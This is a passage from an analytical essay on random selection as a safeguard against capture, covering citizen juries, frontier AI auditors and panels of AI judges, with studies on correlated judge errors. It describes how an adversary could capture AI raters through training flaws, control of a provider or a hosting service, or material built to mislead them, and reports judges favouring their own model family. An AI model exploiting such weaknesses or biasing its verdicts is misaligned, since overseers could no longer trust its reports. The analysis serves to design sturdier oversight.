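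The *Constitution* also names Anytus, a general on trial for losing the town of Pylos in 409 BC, as the first man to bribe a jury. Jurors at that time probably sat in the same court all year, which would have given him much longer to find them.

### Ordinary citizens and captured experts

In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political theorist Bagg proposes a modern version, a "citizen oversight jury" that would decide whether officials had favoured a private interest over the public, for example when approving a merger or a defence contract. The jury would be drawn from the general population and sit for a few days or weeks at most.

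Bagg sees three advantages of randomly selected jurors over appointed or elected overseers. Powerful interests can't influence who is selected, jurors don't share the blind spots of a political class, and they have no career in the field to protect. An official may favour a company in the hope of a job there later, which is hard to prove. A company that wants to influence a juror has to use cash or threats, which are easier to police. Courts already protect jurors with anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the trial.

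In the model's terms, such a jury is drawn from a huge pool with a tiny corrupt share. If 1% of citizens would vote as a company wished, seven jurors would be enough to keep the risk of capture below one in a million. Jurors' mistakes are a much bigger concern, especially when they share a cause.

The critics' main objection is that citizens who know little about a subject depend on the experts who inform them and the officials who run the meetings, and a company can capture those people instead. Bagg cites Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick, who argue that shorter terms only increase this dependence. If all the jurors always follow the advice of one expert who has a 25% chance of being captured, the risk is 25% for a jury of any size.

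Bagg accepts this objection to randomly chosen legislatures, whose members would need years of training to weigh one policy against another. An oversight jury would instead answer one yes-or-no question by a standard set in advance. It would get most of its information from openly partisan advocates on each side, so nobody could present a private interest as neutral advice.

This answer is convincing where both sides can afford good experts and see the same evidence. It is weaker where nearly everyone who understands the subject works for the industry, or only the company has the evidence. Bagg's greatest worry, however, is that another body with veto power would obstruct reform.

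### Auditors of AI companies

Companies developing the most advanced AI models are a hard case for all these reasons. An auditor needs rare expertise and access to confidential information, and has few possible clients. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant such access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence what assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

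In July 2026, Illinois passed the first US state law requiring independent audits of frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. The developer itself hires the auditor each year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, notes that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, which can't depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that the auditor must have "demonstrated competence".

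These rules prevent a developer from paying for a particular verdict, but an auditor can still hope to be hired again next year. The factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors, and the rules there limited how many years in a row a factory could use the same firm. The Gujarat experiment added repeat readings by independent engineers. According to DLA Piper (2026), no state body in Illinois has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports.

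Neither California nor New York required audits when Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compared the state laws in July. Latham & Watkins point out that both states required large developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

To draw auditors at random, a state would need a register of qualified firms. Suppose the register lists 12 firms, three of which are captured by a developer because they depend on it for other work. If the developer chooses its own auditor, it can pick one of the three every time. If the state draws one firm at random, the risk of capture is 25%. If the state draws three firms and they decide by majority, the developer needs at least two captured firms on the panel. Of the C(12, 3) = 220 possible panels, 3 × 9 = 27 have two captured firms and one has three, so the risk is 28/220, or 12.7%.

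Having more people on the panel doesn't change this. Suppose each firm has 20 auditors and each of the three drawn firms sends five. Colleagues share an employer that wants to keep its client, so they are likely to be corrupt together, and two captured firms provide ten of the 15 votes. The risk should therefore be calculated by counting firms, which still gives 12.7%. Treating the panel as 15 people drawn from 240, 60 of them corrupt, would underestimate the risk at 1.4%.

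Even separate firms may not be independent of each other. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms without enough expertise could use subcontractors or form consortia. If all three firms rely on the same subcontractor to test for biological risks, the panel has only one independent opinion on that question.

With so few firms, small changes have large effects:

| Situation | Risk of capture |
|---|---|
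| Three of 12 firms captured, three drawn | 12.7% |
| Four of the nine honest firms recuse themselves | 28.6% |
| One more firm is captured | 23.6% |
| The state draws five firms | 4.5% |
| The state draws seven firms | 0 |
| The state draws seven firms, but four are captured | 7.1% |

If only three firms are captured, they can't control a committee of seven, but every developer would need more than half the industry to audit it. A cheaper option is to draw three firms that report separately and let any one of them raise an alarm. The developer then avoids an alarm only if all three firms drawn are captured, which has a 1 in 220 chance, or 0.45%. A rival that had captured a single firm could raise false alarms, so the state would need to investigate every alarm.

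These figures cover only static capture. The developer will know which firms are auditing it, because they interview its staff and examine its systems. It can then offer them other work at any point during the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

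They also want the number of auditors to grow quickly. Suppose the register grows from 12 firms to 24 and the state still draws three. If none of the new firms is captured, the risk falls from 12.7% to 3.2%. If a quarter of the new firms are captured too, the risk rises slightly, from 12.7% to 14.3%.

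## How well does the model fit AI raters?

An AI rater, or judge, is a language model that receives a case with instructions and returns a vote or a score. An organiser can fill 15 or 1,500 seats with AI raters in seconds, but few companies make the models, so the pool can be even smaller than a register of 12 audit firms.

### Copies of one model

Fifteen copies of one model are effectively one committee member with 15 votes. If training left a flaw in the model, every copy has it, and whoever controls the model controls every copy.

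Copies of a model don't always vote alike, because models choose their words partly at random. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that this randomness adds little independence. In panels of copies of Alibaba's Qwen3, the correlation between the copies' errors was 0.944 to 0.972 on one benchmark. The formula for the effective number of votes gives 1.02 to 1.05 for five such copies. One Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with a single copy to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Errors were less correlated among copies of a MiniMax model, at about 0.7, but five of those copies still count as only 1.3 or 1.4 votes.

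Retraining the model doesn't help much either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random numbers used in training. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second judge added 0.11 effective votes to the panel.

An organiser should therefore count model families, meaning the related models of one developer, instead of seats.

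### How an adversary captures a model

In static capture, the model has a flaw or bias from training that suits the adversary, or the adversary controls the company that provides the model. TRUST, the auditing system discussed earlier, assumes that neither happens to its language models. In adaptive capture, the adversary shapes the material under review to mislead the models in use.

In either case, the adversary needs no more effort to capture a larger committee. A manufacturer that bribes auditors has to pay each of them, but a flaw in a model affects all its copies, and the manufacturer can exploit it again for its next product.

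Hiding the draw also helps less. Suppose three of seven families will vote. An adversary that knows which three has to compromise two of them, while one that doesn't know needs four of the seven for better than even odds of capturing a majority, which is only twice as many. For the certification body's panel of 15, secrecy raised the number from eight auditors to 200.

AI raters have some advantages over people. A fresh copy carries no memory from one case to the next, so it can't return a favour or hope to be hired again. Nobody can bribe it in person. The organiser can also start it at the last moment and shut it down after one vote, whereas few human auditors would accept a last-minute appointment for a single vote.

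AI raters are also easier to test. If a model gets all 1,000 test cases right, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is 0.3%. But this limit applies only to cases like those tested, so a flaw that affects only one manufacturer's products could go unnoticed.

AI raters can also fail to vote. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) reports how often a program couldn't read a judge's answer. The average rate was 0.59% on one dataset and 3.38% on another, where the smallest model's rate was 33%.

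### A draw from seven families

Suppose seven companies each offer one model family and an adversary has compromised two. The organiser draws three families, and the majority decides. There are C(7, 3) = 35 possible panels. Five of them contain both compromised families, so the chance of capture is 5/35, or 14%.

Giving each of the three families five votes makes a panel of 15, but the risk is still 14%. Drawing a family separately for each of the 15 seats, with repeats allowed, would reduce the risk to 3.8%. But such a panel only approximates a vote by all seven families, which the adversary can't win by controlling two.

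| Families compromised | One drawn | Three drawn | Five drawn | All seven vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 43% | 37% | 29% | 0 |
| 4 | 57% | 63% | 71% | 100% |

With only seven families, an organiser who can afford to ask them all should usually do so instead of drawing a panel. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), 21 AI votes cost about two cents per product.

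The remaining risk is that most of the pool is compromised. If each family is compromised independently with probability 10%, there is a 0.27% chance that four or more of the seven are compromised. Getting that chance below one in a million would take 23 independent families.

### Nine judges, two votes

Kohli tested how independent AI judges are, using nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

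The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had made errors independently at their measured rates, all nine would have been right on about 29 items and wrong on fewer than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of these answers were wrong.

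The same nine judges did similarly on three other datasets of 1,000 items each:

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs from another source | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better AI response | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

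A single judge did better than the panel on three of the four tasks, although an organiser would need the correct answers to know which judge to pick.

Models from different developers still made correlated errors. The correlation averaged 0.39 for pairs from different families, only slightly below the figure of about 0.44 for pairs from the same family. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the instructions changed almost nothing, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

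Some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous items rather than mistakes by the judges. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half the annotators had chosen the "correct" answer. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

### Are people more independent?

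Kohli reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for simulated human panels, about twice the figure for the models. The simulation drew ten labels for each item from the pooled answers of the 100 annotators, as if the annotators were interchangeable.

The simulated panels have ten members and the AI panel has nine, but this makes little difference. Solving the formula for the correlation between people gives 0.08 to 0.16, so nine people would be equivalent to 3.9 to 5.5 independent votes.

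The choice of correct answer matters more. The correct answer is the most common one among the same 100 people, so if most of them make the same mistake, that mistake counts as correct. The calculation therefore leaves out the most widely shared human errors but includes all of the models' shared errors. Pooling the answers also removes any record of who gave which answer, so the simulation can't reveal groups of people who tend to err together, such as colleagues trained by the same firm.

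*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested a panel of 32 models on the same three kinds of sentence task. By the usual calculation, the panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes, about the same as Kohli's nine models. The paper also compared the panel with groups of people, who were again simulated, this time by drawing independently from the annotators' answers. It took 2.3 to 3.75 of these people to reproduce the annotators' range of opinion as well as the panel did, or 4.2 to 6.5 when the comparison was based on the variety of errors. The number of people a panel is worth therefore depends on what the organiser wants from it.

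The low figure for AI panels is well supported, but the claim that human panels are twice as independent is unproven. Testing it would require the same people to judge many cases whose answers are known from another source.

### Seven families with three prompts each

Scarinci and colleagues asked AI judges to check claims about 12,726 products, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. They used seven model families with three prompts each, for 21 configurations in total.

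The correlation between errors was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and the 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. With one configuration from each of the seven families, the formula gives 2.3 votes, so the other 14 configurations add about 0.3 of a vote.

Varying the model family helped more than varying the prompt. Three families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. All 21 configurations together reached 95.2%, three percentage points better than the best single one.

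Scarinci and colleagues chose the correct answers in a way that favours the panel, so their result may not contradict Kohli's finding that panels barely beat their best member. Each product came with a label from the program that generated the data. If the panel's majority agreed with that label, the label counted as correct without human review. This happened for 88.9% of the products, and an expert decided the rest. An expert also checked 400 of the agreed cases and found 12 wrong.

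### Newer models

Better models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors can be more alike. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of AI responses. The three judges were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.41 independent votes.

| Panel | Judges | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
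| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| The same three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Those six plus five smaller open models | 11 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The smaller models added almost two effective votes because their errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of the leading models. The panel of three was still the most accurate. On a second dataset, about safety, the panel of 11 was the most accurate, at 71.3%. An organiser should therefore check a panel's accuracy directly instead of maximising its effective number of votes.

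Each of the three leading models made only about 32 errors on the 400 pairs, so the correlation has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.42 to 0.68. Mistakes in the reference answers could also inflate the correlation. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong and two judges each make real errors 5% of the time, independently of each other. Both judges will usually be marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong, and this alone produces a correlation of 0.33.

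*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also tested more capable judges. Taking the median of several judges' scores didn't clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of cases.

Choosing judges that differ from one another can make a panel more accurate. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of 32 models and replaced at most two of them with models ranked 15th or lower. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and their errors were more varied. The removed models were individually strong but duplicated others on the panel.

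### Shared mistakes and corruption

All these studies measure honest mistakes and none includes an adversary, so 2.18 effective votes doesn't mean that capturing two models is enough. Someone who wanted to control five of Kohli's nine votes through the providers would need to capture at least three companies: OpenAI, Meta and one other.

Shared mistakes suggest that whatever misleads one model may mislead others, which would make adaptive capture easier, but the studies don't test this.

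They also show that an adversary can often rely on honest mistakes. Suppose all seven families vote on an unsafe product, and each uncompromised family wrongly approves 10% of such products. The table shows how often the product passes. The correlated case uses a beta mixture (the model of shared failures introduced earlier), which closely predicted the accuracy of small panels of copies in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*.

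| | Independent mistakes | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No family compromised | 0.27% | 7.2% |
| Two families compromised | 8.1% | 13.2% |

If mistakes are independent, two compromised families make a wrong approval 30 times as likely. If mistakes are about as correlated as Kohli measured, the two families make it less than twice as likely, because the panel already makes many mistakes without them. In that case, reducing shared mistakes may protect the decision more than finding the compromised families.

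A panel can be unsound even when its average correlation is low. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. An adversary who had compromised a few models could produce the same pattern.

Models from separate developers can also share a weak point that error correlations don't reveal. Scarinci and colleagues reached all seven model families through one hosting service, Amazon's Bedrock, so anyone who controlled that service could change every vote.

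### Judges that favour their own family

AI raters can be biased even without an adversary. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four families of models judge one another's answers. Because a strong family deserves more votes, the study compared the support that each family's answers received from different judges. Judges from the same family as the answer gave it 6.7 percentage points more support on average, with a range of 3.4 to 8.4.

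The preference may come from familiarity, since models predicted text from their own family more easily. Adjusting for this shrank the preference by 61%, but the paper doesn't claim that familiarity causes it.

A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates changed 18.5% of the results compared with a balanced panel of all four families. Not all of that is favouritism, because removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of the results, and on 55.4% of pairs a judge picked a different winner when the answers appeared in the opposite order. All four families are fairly old, so newer models may behave differently.

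Recusal is easier to enforce with AI raters than with human reviewers, because the organiser knows which family each judge belongs to. But it shrinks an already small pool. If one of the five honest families is recused and the organiser draws three of the remaining six, the chance that the two compromised families capture the panel rises from 14% to 20%.

### Protecting panels that give scores

Many AI panels average their judges' scores, as in peer review. To limit the influence of extreme scores, Acharya and colleagues replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. If each judge gives a single number, this is the ordinary median, and one corrupt judge out of three can't push it outside the range of the other two scores.

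The scores came from 13 models, but the tests used committees of three. The simulation represented corruption by replacing individual scores, at rates of up to 50%. In one test, judges rated five qualities on a scale from 0 to 4, and the simulation replaced 30% of the ratings with random extremes. The typical error was 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. Without corruption, the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4%.

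The paper also reports a 540-fold improvement, but in that test the corrupt scores were often far outside the scale. An organiser could simply reject such scores.

The theory behind the method assumes that fewer than half of the judges are corrupt on average and that the uncorrupted judges are right on average. The second assumption is doubtful for AI raters, because if training has given all the models the same bias, their median has it too.

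The main guarantee also requires the judges' errors to be independent. Acharya and colleagues offer a version for correlated judges, in which the error stays within a certain limit with probability of at least

1 − 1/(b² × effective number of judges)

where b is a parameter that must be below one half. By their own measurements, three judges are worth 1.45 to 1.58 independent ones. The formula then gives a negative probability for every permitted b, so it guarantees nothing, although the paper calls the result "non-trivial". It would need more than four effective judges, and at the measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53, no panel can exceed about 2.2. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

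In those experiments, each judge's score is also corrupted independently. At a corruption rate of 30%, at least two of the three scores are corrupt 22% of the time. A flaw shared by all three judges would corrupt the median every time it appeared.

### Committees of people and models

People and models are vulnerable to different kinds of corruption, so mixed panels seem attractive. Kohli leaves open whether they would be more independent. One reason to doubt it is that about 70% of the items that all nine models got wrong were among the third of items on which people disagreed most.

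The risk of capture depends heavily on how an organiser combines AI raters with auditors. Suppose the certification body gives five of its 15 seats to AI raters and draws ten auditors for the rest. If one flaw affects all five AI raters, the manufacturer needs only three of the ten auditors for a majority. When a quarter of the auditors are corrupt, thechance of capture is then 48%, compared with 1.5% for a committee of 15 auditors and no AI.

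A safer rule is to require approval from two separate panels, such as one of 15 auditors and one of three of the seven model families. If two families are compromised, the manufacturer captures both panels 0.2% of the time. But a rival who wants a rejection needs to capture only one panel, and would succeed 16% of the time with the same level of corruption.

The auditors must also decide before they see the models' verdict. If they adopt that verdict in half the cases, the manufacturer's chance of approval rises from 0.2% to 7%.

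AI raters can also decide most cases and leave the rest to people. Scarinci and colleagues sent an expert only the 1,416 products on which the panel disagreed with the original label. They also audited 400 cases where the panel and the label agreed. The panel was unanimous in 100 of these, and the expert found no errors in those 100. This is much better than the 9.1% error rate for Kohli's unanimous panels, though the task was more clear-cut and the original label also had to agree.

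If people review only the cases on which the models disagree, an adversary who can make the models agree avoids human review. Random audits of the agreed cases help if corruption is widespread. If 1% of the 11,310 agreed cases were corrupt, a random audit of 400 would have a 98% chance of including at least one corrupt case. But if the adversary cares about only one product, the audit has only a 3.5% chance of including it.

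*JuryProbe* (2026) addresses part of this problem for panels that check facts without access to sources, where several judges may miss the same false claim. When it rates an approval as high-risk, it sends the claim to be checked against evidence, even if the judges agreed. An organiser could similarly have people review every product whose approval is valuable enough to attract an adversary, whatever the models decide.
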